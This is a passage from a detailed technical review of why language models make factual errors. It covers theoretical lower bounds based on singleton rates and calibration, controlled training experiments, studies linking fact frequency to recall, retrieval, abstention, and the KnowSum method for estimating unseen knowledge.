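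error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the number of singletons divided by N, and E is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).

If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model would have been the same whatever the date was. The proof in the supplement to the article by Kalai and colleagues therefore treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Nothing the model learned helps classify it, so the expected misclassification rate on such birthdays is one half. Doubling their contribution to the overall misclassification rate gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

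Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The numerator is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46 points. The floor is 20 − 0.55 − 1.46, or about 18.0%.

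The third term allows for chance, and it is large unless there is a great deal of data:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Floor at a 20% singleton rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. As with Shakespeare's words, the first 20% is a share of all draws, here training examples, and not of people. Suppose the text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 ten times each. Then 20% of the people have a birthday that appears once, but there are 8,200 examples, so the singleton rate is only 200/8,200, or about 2.4%.

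The error rate on the left also weights each question by how often it appears in the training data, so Einstein's birthday counts many times, while an obscure official's may count only once. If obscure people make up a larger share of users' questions than of the training data, the model's error rate in use will be higher.

### What happens without calibration

The floor falls as δ rises, and post-training often harms calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They asked each question repeatedly, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned step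 by step before answering were not. This measure of calibration differs from δ, but the results support the general picture that calibration comes from pretraining and can be lost through later changes.

Poor calibration does not necessarily mean fewer errors. For example, suppose two models both know every birthday in their training data, where the missing mass is 20% and nobody ever writes "I don't know". For every other birthday, one model answers "1 January" and the other says "I don't know". The first gets nearly 20% of all questions wrong and the second gets none wrong, even though δ is about 0.2 and the floor is zero for both.

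The second model avoids false answers by abstaining. When a model must answer and each question has exactly one right response, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of their result with no calibration term. OpenAI's preprint describes a simple program that never errs. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to prevent errors, because a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as its training text does and guesses the remaining answers.

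Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They return to the original setting, which has no questions, and replace calibration with *innovation*, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Every training statement in that setting is true, so a model that generates falsehoods must innovate. They prove that the reverse also holds with high probability. They keep the assumptions that true statements are scarce and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but drop calibration and the assumption that unseen statements have the same expected frequency in the source.

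If K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of unseen ones, their main bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

false statements ≥ innovation × (1 − K/(γU))

For the lunches, K is 100,000 and U is about 10 billion. At 99% confidence the factor in brackets is 0.999, so a model that gives 5% of its probability to new lunches gives at least 4.995% to false ones. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so more data helps only if it leads the model to give less probability to new lunches. Das and Srivastava make a similar point about models that look things up. Even if we count the documents such a model can search as part of what it has seen, it may still generate statements found in neither those documents nor its training data.

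Because Das and Srivastava make weaker assumptions, their bound gives a much lower floor when it is expressed in terms of missing mass. The floor is the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus miscalibration and a small term. With a missing mass of 50% and 100,000 true lunches, it is at most 0.0005%, compared with 43.5% from Kalai and Vempala. The innovation rate is much more informative, and a developer can measure it by checking generated statements against the training data.

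There is little evidence that it works outside the theory. Das and Srivastava trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and labelled about 900 of the generated texts by hand. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of texts that did not pass for a review. But passing for a review is different from being factually true, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models. A modern model can also state a known fact in words that appear nowhere in its training data. Das and Srivastava suggest counting a text as new only if its meaning is far enough from that of every training text, and this gave similar results in their small test.

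### References that appear often and are still invented

The theorem gives no reason to expect many invented book and article references. Authors and publishers want attention for their work, so a title usually appears in several places, such as a personal web page, a CV, a publisher's site and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala conclude that few references should be singletons, although they did not count them. Yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested whether the references that models produced were real, with these results for four open-weight models:

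| Model | References produced | Share invented |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% |

These rates do not contradict the theorem, since a floor near zero is compatible with any error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poor models, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text. Kalai and Vempala had earlier pointed to limited capacity, because a model has to store references alongside a vast number of other facts. Both explanations are plausible, but neither gives a way to predict the 28.9% or the 49.4%. A low singleton rate is therefore not evidence that a model is reliable on that type of fact.

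### A floor for base models, where oversight needs a ceiling

Outsiders can rarely calculate even the floor for a commercial model because, as Das and Srivastava note, they seldom have its training data. Estimates from a sample of similar web text would usually be too high, because many facts that are repeated in the full data appear only once in a sample. For example, a fact with ten mentions has about a 39% chance of appearing exactly once in a random tenth of the text. Even an outsider with all the data would have to recognize the same fact in different wordings. Kalai and Vempala warn that measuring calibration at the level of meaning may be computationally infeasible.

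An overseer wants to know that the share of uncaught errors is below some limit in the model people actually use, and even a precise floor would not show this. The theorem gives a minimum only for the base model's error rate, and it has no bearing on u or d. If a base model has a floor of 18% on birthdays, the finished chatbot might still get 1% of them wrong because it usually abstains, or 60% because its users ask about obscure people.

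Theorem 3 does have a second half that looks like the missing ceiling. It states that, with probability at least 99%, the error rate is at most

sr − sr/(E + 1) + 13/√N

where E is here the largest number of wrong answers to any question. In the birthday case this comes to 20.1%. But it applies only to one particular calibrated model, which Kalai and colleagues constructed for the proof. That model memorizes every answer in its training data, and for the remaining questions it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a random date. The result shows that the 18.0% floor cannot be raised by much, and places no limit on the errors of any other model.

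## Testing the theorem on models trained with known fact frequencies

Testing the theorem requires knowing how often each fact appears in a model's training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own training data for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They varied the singleton rate, trained small models on the resulting data and counted the false statements the models generated. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026.

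### Setting the singleton rate

The researchers start with a list of true facts and give each one a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution. The chance that a fact gets at least x copies is x^(−α), where α is the shape parameter. If α is 1, one fact in ten gets ten or more copies, and one in 100 gets 100 or more. If α is 3, only one in 1,000 gets ten or more. They then draw the training examples at random from all the copies, putting each one back after drawing it.

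When α is small, a few facts appear repeatedly and singletons are scarce. As α grows, the facts become almost equally common, and most examples are singletons as long as the list is much longer than the sample. Miao and Kearns also tried Gaussian and Poisson distributions, but these gave too narrow a range of singleton rates.

### Film facts and a slope of one half

The simplest models in the study are *bigram* models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each fact had six parts, taken from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 examples and then generated 10,000 statements.

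The chain produces a false statement when it switches from one film to another. Suppose the model has generated "Denis Villeneuve, science fiction". It picks the year based only on "science fiction", so it may pick the year of another director's film. If one science-fiction film dominates the training data, the director and the year will usually both come from that film, and the statement will be true.

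As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem can still hold when this share is well below the singleton rate, because its floor is roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. At a singleton rate of 40%, for example, 20% false statements is consistent with the theorem if miscalibration is at least 20 percentage points.

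When the singleton rate is near 100%, almost everything a calibrated model generates would be false. The bigram model instead produced true statements about half the time. Most of these were presumably copies of training examples, which would make up very little of any fresh text. The model therefore put about 50 percentage points too much probability on facts it had seen, and this miscalibration lowers the theorem's floor from about 100% to about 50%.

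The theorem does not predict a slope of one half, and the slope can be very different for other models. Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equation and fitting its coefficients, but found that these varied too much with the type of model, its size and the data. Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment on 10,000 seven-part biographies from the same study, with models that use between one and four previous items. Every generated statement that was not in the training data was false, but the models that used three or more previous items rarely generated one, so they made hardly any errors. The singleton rate alone is not enough to identify which of these models were reliable.

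### Biographies and larger models

For the second experiment, Miao and Kearns *fine-tuned* (further trained) four existing language models on new material. The models were T5-small, T5-large, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which are tiny by current standards, with about 60 million to 770 million parameters. The training sets contained 10,000 made-up biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%.

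The experiments measured both the share of false statements in biographies the model wrote freely and the share of wrong completions for prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". These two rates can differ a great deal, because when the model writes freely, its output also determines whom the biography is about. Models trained on data with lower singleton rates learned faster and had lower error rates on both measures.

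One weakness of the Pareto method is that data with more singletons usually also contains a greater variety of facts, and the variety might be causing the errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues separated the two for chemical formulas, where a singleton is a combination of elements that appears once in the training data. They kept the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of combinations at 5,000, and varied the singleton rate from 0% to 40%. The model still found more correct new formulas as the rate rose. This is only indirect evidence about false statements, since the test counted correct answers.

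Their main experiment used much larger models than Miao and Kearns did, including gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. When they tested it on formulas held back from the same database as the training data, it produced both false formulas and correct new ones more often as the singleton rate rose. So the effect has the same direction in at least one fairly modern model, though for formulas rather than biographical facts.

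### Repeating a few examples on purpose

According to the theorem, a model can make fewer false statements if it is more miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns tried to exploit this by making their models overconfident in facts the models had already seen. In the bigram models, they added extra counts for some of the training examples. Adding counts for 312 of the 5,000 examples halved the share of false statements in some cases, but adding them for all 5,000 had no effect because every count rose in proportion.

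They tried the same idea on T5-small, using data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. After two-thirds of the training, they began repeating a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and false statements in freely written biographies fell by roughly 40%.

Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to facts it has seen and 40% to false statements. If repetition moves 16 percentage points from the false statements to the repeated facts, the false share falls to 24%, a 40% reduction. The model has learned no new facts but writes about the repeated people more often. Miao and Kearns warn about this side effect and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one feature inside it.

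The 40% reduction is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots make errors, because their users choose the subject. On prompted completions, the error rate dipped slightly after the repetition began and then levelled off, while under ordinary training it kept falling slowly. The ordinary model would have been slightly more likely to answer correctly when asked for a particular person's birthday.

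The results also depended on the design of the model and on when the repetition took place:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, T5-large | Little or no change | Fewer false statements | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large | 8–10% fewer false statements | More false statements | Little or no change |

Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so 8–10% is a more relevant figure than 40%. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference comes from how the two designs process text, but they did not test this. In a wider search over settings, the largest reduction was 62%, which took 2.5 times the usual computation.

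Miao and Kearns write that repetition significantly reduced false statements in six of eight configurations (p < 0.01). However, the significance test they describe compares the model's calibration before and after repetition. The difference was significant in every configuration except those with a repetition factor of 1, the lowest. This is good evidence that repetition changes calibration, but it does not test whether false statements became rarer.

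A partial replication found a weaker effect. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, invented statements that link a person, a food and a place. They declared 2,000 of 25,000 possible combinations true and trained a bigram model on 200 examples. Repeating some facts ten times reduced false statements only modestly, and more repetition did not always help more. They also added random noise to the model's counts, a technique for protecting private data. Noise also makes a model miscalibrated, but false statements became steadily more common as the noise increased. Miscalibration thus helps only if it moves probability towards true statements, and noise moves some probability to combinations the model has never seen.

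Repetition does not guarantee that a model learns a fact either. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, at controlled frequencies. Without privacy noise, it learned even facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data, but with strong noise it failed to learn facts it had been trained on 900 times.

Emphasizing known facts in training can also make a model worse at recognizing what it does not know. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), small models learned to judge whether a random string was on a list they had memorized. When training gave more weight to strings on the list, the models wrongly accepted many more strings that were not on it. They had too little memory to raise their confidence in the facts without also raising it for some non-facts. The task differs from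 writing biographies, but a chatbot has to make a similar judgement when it decides whether to give a birthday or abstain.

Repetition also distorts the singleton rate. If 5% of 10,000 examples appear ten times each, the training text grows to 14,500 examples and a singleton rate of 27.65% falls to about 18%, even though the share of the source that the model has never seen is unchanged. Deduplication, the common practice of removing repeated text, raises the rate. If a developer removes every duplicate, each remaining fact is a singleton and the rate is 100%. Applying the theorem therefore requires counts from before any repetition or deduplication.

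### A measurable form of the bound

The miscalibration term in the theorem depends on how often each fact appears in the source, which is normally unknown. Miao and Kearns replace it with a quantity that can be calculated from a sample. They sort statements into b groups according to the probability that the model gives them. For each group, p is the share of the sample that falls into it and g is the share of the model's total probability. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far apart these shares are:

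D = sum over all groups of p × ln(p/g)

It is zero if the shares match in every group. The new bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

false statements ≥ f₁/N − √(D/2) − (3/γ)·(T/F) − √(6·ln(12/γ)/N) − √((b·ln 2 + ln(2/γ))/(2N))

The second term replaces miscalibration, and the last term allows for chance differences between the sample and the source. Suppose there are only two groups, and the more probable statements make up 80% of the sample but get 90% of the model's probability. Then D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.044, and √(D/2) is 14.9 percentage points. The actual gap is only 10 points, so √(D/2) overstates it by about five points.

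For 99% confidence and N = 100,000, the last two terms are 2.1 and 0.6 percentage points. If false statements far outnumber true ones, the third term is negligible, and a singleton rate of 30% gives a floor of about 12%. Miao and Kearns used finer groups, about 200 of them, which raises the last term to 2.7 points and lowers the floor to about 10%.

However, Miao and Kearns calculate p from the training data itself, so the bound fails for a model that memorizes. The earlier example of a model that only repeats its training documents shows why. Its probabilities match the training data exactly, so D is zero. With a singleton rate of 50% and a large N, the formula then gives a floor of nearly 50%. The original theorem, which compares the model with the source, correctly gives a floor of zero.

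Calculating p from a fresh sample of the same source fixes this. The memorizing model would assign zero probability to about half of the statements in that sample, so D would be infinite and the floor would disappear, as it should. In the bigram experiments, the divergence closely tracked the true miscalibration, perhaps because bigram models are too simple to reproduce their training data exactly.

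To use the bound, an auditor would need four things:

- the number of times each fact appears in the original training data
- a fresh sample of facts from the same source
- the probability that the model gives to each statement in that sample, added up over all the ways of wording it
- a large batch of the model's own statements with their probabilities, to estimate its total probability in each group

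A developer could probably collect all this for a narrow type of fact with a standard wording, such as dates of birth. The fresh sample would be the hardest to get, because developers tend to train on all the suitable text they can find, and text written later may come from a different mix of sources.

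## How accuracy falls as facts get rarer

Miao and Kearns built their own training data, so they knew how often each fact appeared in it. For a model trained on ordinary web text, researchers have to count those appearances. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for models of the early 2020s in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, and found that accuracy fell steeply as facts became rarer. Later studies have confirmed the pattern but explained it differently, in a way that makes errors harder to predict from counts.

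### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, which draws on quiz websites, and Natural Questions, which draws on Google searches. They treated a document as relevant to the question of where the poet Dante was born if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. A plain text search would confuse the poet with other people called Dante, so they used an *entity linker*, a program that matches each name in a text to an entry in a database of people, places and things. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

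The counts are rough. When the researchers read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. A count of 30 may therefore mean that only ten documents state the fact. The researchers also dropped every question with a count of zero, assuming that the linker had failed, so their curves do not cover facts missing from the training text.

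BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. Smaller models showed the same pattern with lower accuracy. Counting documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also predicted accuracy over the whole set of questions, but not for questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. So a person's fame is a poor guide to whether a model knows an obscure fact about them.

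The evidence is against rare questions being harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest ones. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Removing the documents made little difference on questions with few, because the first model had rarely got those right either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relevant documents cause a model to know common facts, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

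To find out whether larger models would solve the problem, the researchers plotted accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of BLOOM's size, and the points lay close to a straight line. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 instead, and the estimate also varied with the model family and the question set. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, and this one assumed that only model size would change.

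Training on more text seemed unlikely to help much with rare facts, because the five collections that Kandpal and colleagues examined largely agreed on which facts were rare, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. This agreement suggests that outsiders can use counts from a public collection to estimate roughly which facts are rare in a company's private one.

### Page views as a substitute for counts

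A much easier way to measure rarity is to count the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used this measure to build PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects that range from famous to obscure. They took 16 kinds of facts from the database Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth, and turned them into questions using fixed templates.

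The best model Mallen and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3, got 35% of all the questions right but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. Two much smaller models got 15% and 16% of those 4,000 right. Mallen's group concluded that greater size helps mainly with popular facts, but Kandpal and colleagues wrote that it helps a great deal with rare facts too. The two groups used different questions and definitions of "rare", so each may be right about its own data.

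Some kinds of fact are easy to guess. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in and hardly depended on the subject's popularity, probably because the name often indicates the country. When asked about colours, models often gave the most common answer, such as red. A right answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the fact, and guessing also produces a confident error whenever the likely answer is wrong.

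Page views also measure the popularity of the subject rather than the fact, a weakness Kandpal and colleagues found in counts of a single name. In *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead counted how many facts Wikidata holds about a subject, and noted that the long tail has no widely accepted definition. GPT-3 answered 26.5% of questions correctly for subjects with 15 to 100 facts and 22.1% for subjects with fewer than three.

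Kumar and colleagues also checked 100 of the answers marked wrong for the rarest subjects and found that only 45 were simply wrong. Another 19 were more or less specific than the expected answer, as when a model says that a band formed in South Korea and the answer key says Seoul. Twelve came from badly generated questions, and nine were correct answers in a different form. If those 100 are typical, plain errors account for only about 35 percentage points of the measured 77.9% error rate. Automatic question writing makes it practical to test thousands of rare facts, but in this case it would have more than doubled the apparent error rate.

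### Frequent facts that a model still misses

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo through its training. OLMo has seven billion parameters, and its developers publish its training text and saved copies from different stages. At each stage, the researchers asked it for 1,197 facts in 12 languages, and they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

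After 50,000 training steps, OLMo already answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, and the next 350,000 steps added little. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalled it was already 0.95 by step 30,000, and it was 0.93 at step 400,000.

In these figures, frequency predicts the average success rate almost perfectly, but it predicts individual answers much less well. On PopQA, the correlation between a subject's popularity and whether GPT-3 got the question right was only about 0.4. Liu and colleagues tested a simple rule for individual facts, which predicts that the model knows a fact if the number of documents is above a threshold. The best threshold for English was 108 documents, and the rule was right for 82% of facts. Always predicting success would be right for about 80%, because OLMo knew about that many of the facts.

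The rule was wrong about roughly 215 English facts. Only seven of these were below the threshold but recalled by OLMo anyway. The other 200 or so had at least 108 documents each, and OLMo still got them wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed more exposure to those facts or may have been sensitive to how the question was worded.

Counts in one language can also understate a model's exposure to a fact. In Arabic, the best threshold was 3,485 documents, but OLMo correctly recalled 209 facts that fell below it. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to knowledge carried over from English. Many of them involved relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so lucky guesses may account for some.

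### Encoded but not recalled

A model can get a question wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but fails to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model has *encoded* a fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. One passage introduces Love and Money, a Scottish band, and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model either continues the text or, in another version of the test, answers a question placed at the end. The researchers repeat each test eight times and count a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers in either version are right. They don't let the model reason before answering, because it might then work out the answer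 from other facts.

To test *recall*, they remove the passage and ask four questions. Two are direct (who was the bassist?) and two are reversed (which band did Bobby Paterson help to form?), with a formal and a conversational wording of each. A fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four. The researchers compared the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with the most viewed fifth, with these results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

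| | Least viewed fifth | Most viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Share of encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Share of encoded facts recalled once reasoning is allowed | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Out of 1,000 facts from the least viewed pages, the model would have encoded about 945 and recalled about 598 without reasoning. Of the roughly 402 it failed to recall, about 347 would be encoded and only about 55 would be missing from the model. Reasoning helps most with these rare facts, raising recall by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones. The last row slightly overstates this benefit because it counts facts recalled either with or without reasoning, and models sometimes fail to recall a fact with reasoning that they recall without it.

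The size of the recall gap depends partly on the strict definition, which requires a model to pass all four questions about a fact. Suppose a model passes each question with a probability of 89% for rare facts and 96% for popular ones. If the four results were independent, it would pass all four for 63% of the rare facts and 85% of the popular ones, so a gap of seven points per question would become 22 points per fact. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the true gap per question is probably larger than seven points. The figures in the table are not error rates for single questions, and the test for encoding is much more lenient.

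The rare facts in this study are also not very rare. All of them come from Wikipedia, and the researchers chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. The results therefore have little bearing on facts that appear only once in training, which determine the singleton rate. A model may well not have encoded a date that appears in only one obituary.

Smaller models still lack many facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither encoded nor inferred fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. So the early studies may have been right that the models of their time lacked many rare facts. For the strongest models of early 2026, missing knowledge explains a much smaller share of failures, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

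### What document counts can still predict

Frequency remains useful for sorting questions into strata, because models recall rare facts less often than common ones. But no fixed table can convert the number of documents that mention a fact into an error rate, because the same model can fail on a fact in one setting and produce it in another.

Recall depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning narrowed this difference from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for most models, so the models could often recognize an answer they could not produce. Wording alone mattered much less. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between formal and conversational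 versions of the same questions.

Reasoning effort has a larger effect, mostly by helping the model recall facts it has already encoded. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. In the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, asking for step-by-step reasoning made it more likely that at least one of eight answers was right, but less likely that nearly all of them were. Even models trained to reason can recall more when explicitly told to think step by step, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

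*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that models often reason their way to an answer by first recalling related facts, and that the final answer is more likely to be wrong when the model has made up some of those facts. A long chain of plausible details may therefore make an answer look better supported than it is.

An estimate of confident errors on rare facts therefore applies only to the way the model was used in the test. If a company tests a chatbot with reasoning turned off but turns reasoning on for customers, it will probably overestimate the chatbot's errors, especially for rare facts. It may underestimate them if it tests only questions such as "When was this person born?" while its customers ask "Who was born on this day in this village?"

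### Retrieval and web search

A developer can have a program search for relevant text and place it before the question, so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Kandpal and colleagues first tested an ideal case by giving models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, reversing the usual pattern. When an ordinary keyword search supplied three paragraphs instead, the models were still more accurate than without the search at every level of rarity, and they improved most on rare facts.

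Mallen and colleagues found the same benefit on PopQA. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and retrieval beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. Across all the questions, retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% but turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and only 14% of those where it hurt. Using retrieval only for less popular subjects avoided some of these new errors and raised accuracy further.

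That approach fails if the search program also struggles with rare subjects. Kumar and colleagues used a program that other researchers had trained mostly on popular questions, and gave GPT-3 only the top passage. For the rarest subjects, that passage contained the answer 23% of the time, and GPT-3's accuracy fell from 22.1% to 18.2%. Reranking the passages using Wikidata raised accuracy to about 31%, but the method traced a path through Wikidata to the correct answer, which a system in real use would not know in advance.

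Modern models can run several web searches and read the results, and this works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with web search on SimpleQA, a set of such questions with a single answer each. About 3% of the questions in that set are faulty, so there is little room for improvement.

Fan and colleagues then built a harder test from conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and computer code. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, had the lowest rate of hallucinated claims, about 30% with web search and 60% without. Outside the coding questions, a claim counted as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore also counted, so these rates don't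 measure how often answers were false. A common failure was to cite a real and relevant document for details it did not contain. Readers are unlikely to notice this error because the reference looks right when they check it.

Newer models still make mistakes when a question needs a long search. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of many-step searches, the best model was GPT-6.1 Sol, with an answer precision of 68%. The test does not sort its questions by rarity, so it cannot show whether search has closed the gap between common and rare facts. But if a model can find and read one page that states a fact clearly, it no longer matters much how often the fact appeared in its training text. Facts that no public page states, or that several pages state wrongly, remain hard.

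### Wrong answers, missing answers and unverifiable ones

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model is confidently wrong, because the remaining responses include both wrong answers and abstentions. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, recorded the two separately. They sorted people, films, books and other subjects by popularity and divided the list into a head, middle and tail that each had a third of the total popularity. The tail contained over 99.9% of the films. They asked the models for brief answers and told them to reply "unsure" when not confident.

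| Model and group | Right | Wrong | Unsure or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Accuracy fell by more than half for both models. But GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about rare subjects because it abstained much more often, while Llama 2 abstained about as often as before and gave more wrong answers. The accuracy figures alone don't show which model became more likely to answer wrongly as subjects got rarer.

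The error rate also depends on whether the denominator includes questions the model declined to answer. Of the questions GPT-4 did answer, it got 37% wrong in the head and 46% wrong in the tail. Because GPT-4 abstains more often in the tail, a user who asks about an obscure subject is less likely to get a wrong answer than one who asks about a famous subject, but any answer GPT-4 does give is more likely to be wrong. The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the same calculation applies to any model that can abstain.

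When a model writes at length, many of its claims can't be verified. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, starting from one topic and moving outwards through related ones. In a random sample, 94% of claims were found to be true in articles one step from the start, and 56% in articles six steps away. The share of unverifiable claims grew from 4% to 43% as fewer subjects had a Wikipedia page, while the share found to be false stayed below 2%.

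*LLMpedia* interprets this as a lack of sources to check against, not as a rise in hallucination. That may be right, but the data are also consistent with a rise in hallucination. The share of false claims in the most remote articles could be anywhere from about 2%, if every unverifiable claim is true, to about 45%, if every one is false. The accuracy of the checkable claims does not narrow this range much, because facts with a source online are the ones the model is most likely to have learned.

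## KnowSum: estimating how much a model knows but has not said

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces KnowSum, which has the model supply the facts, unlike studies of accuracy, which rely on questions written in advance. KnowSum asks a model for the same kind of item thousands of times, such as names of theorems, then estimates how many more it could name using statistical methods developed for counting unseen species. Asking a model directly how many theorems it knows doesn't work, because the answers are inconsistent or exaggerated.

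The method has five steps:

1. Send the model the same prompt many times. The theorem prompt asks for 20 names, including some rare ones.
2. Discard every answer that an outside source does not confirm. For theorems, a program tries Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki in turn. For diseases, it uses a standard catalogue, the Human Disease Ontology.
3. Merge duplicates. Two theorem names count as one if they lead to the same web page, and two disease names if they have the same catalogue number.
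4. Count how many items appear once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Put these counts into a smoothed Good–Toulmin formula, which predicts how many new items would turn up in t times as many further answers.

The estimated total is the number of items seen plus the predicted number of new ones. The *seen knowledge ratio* is the share of that total already seen.

### Theorems and diseases

Li and colleagues planned to collect 30,000 lists of 20 theorems and 3,000 lists of 50 diseases from each of nine models, which would give 600,000 theorem names and 150,000 disease names per model. They set t to 100. The table gives some of their results, counting only theorems with "theorem" in the name.

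| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

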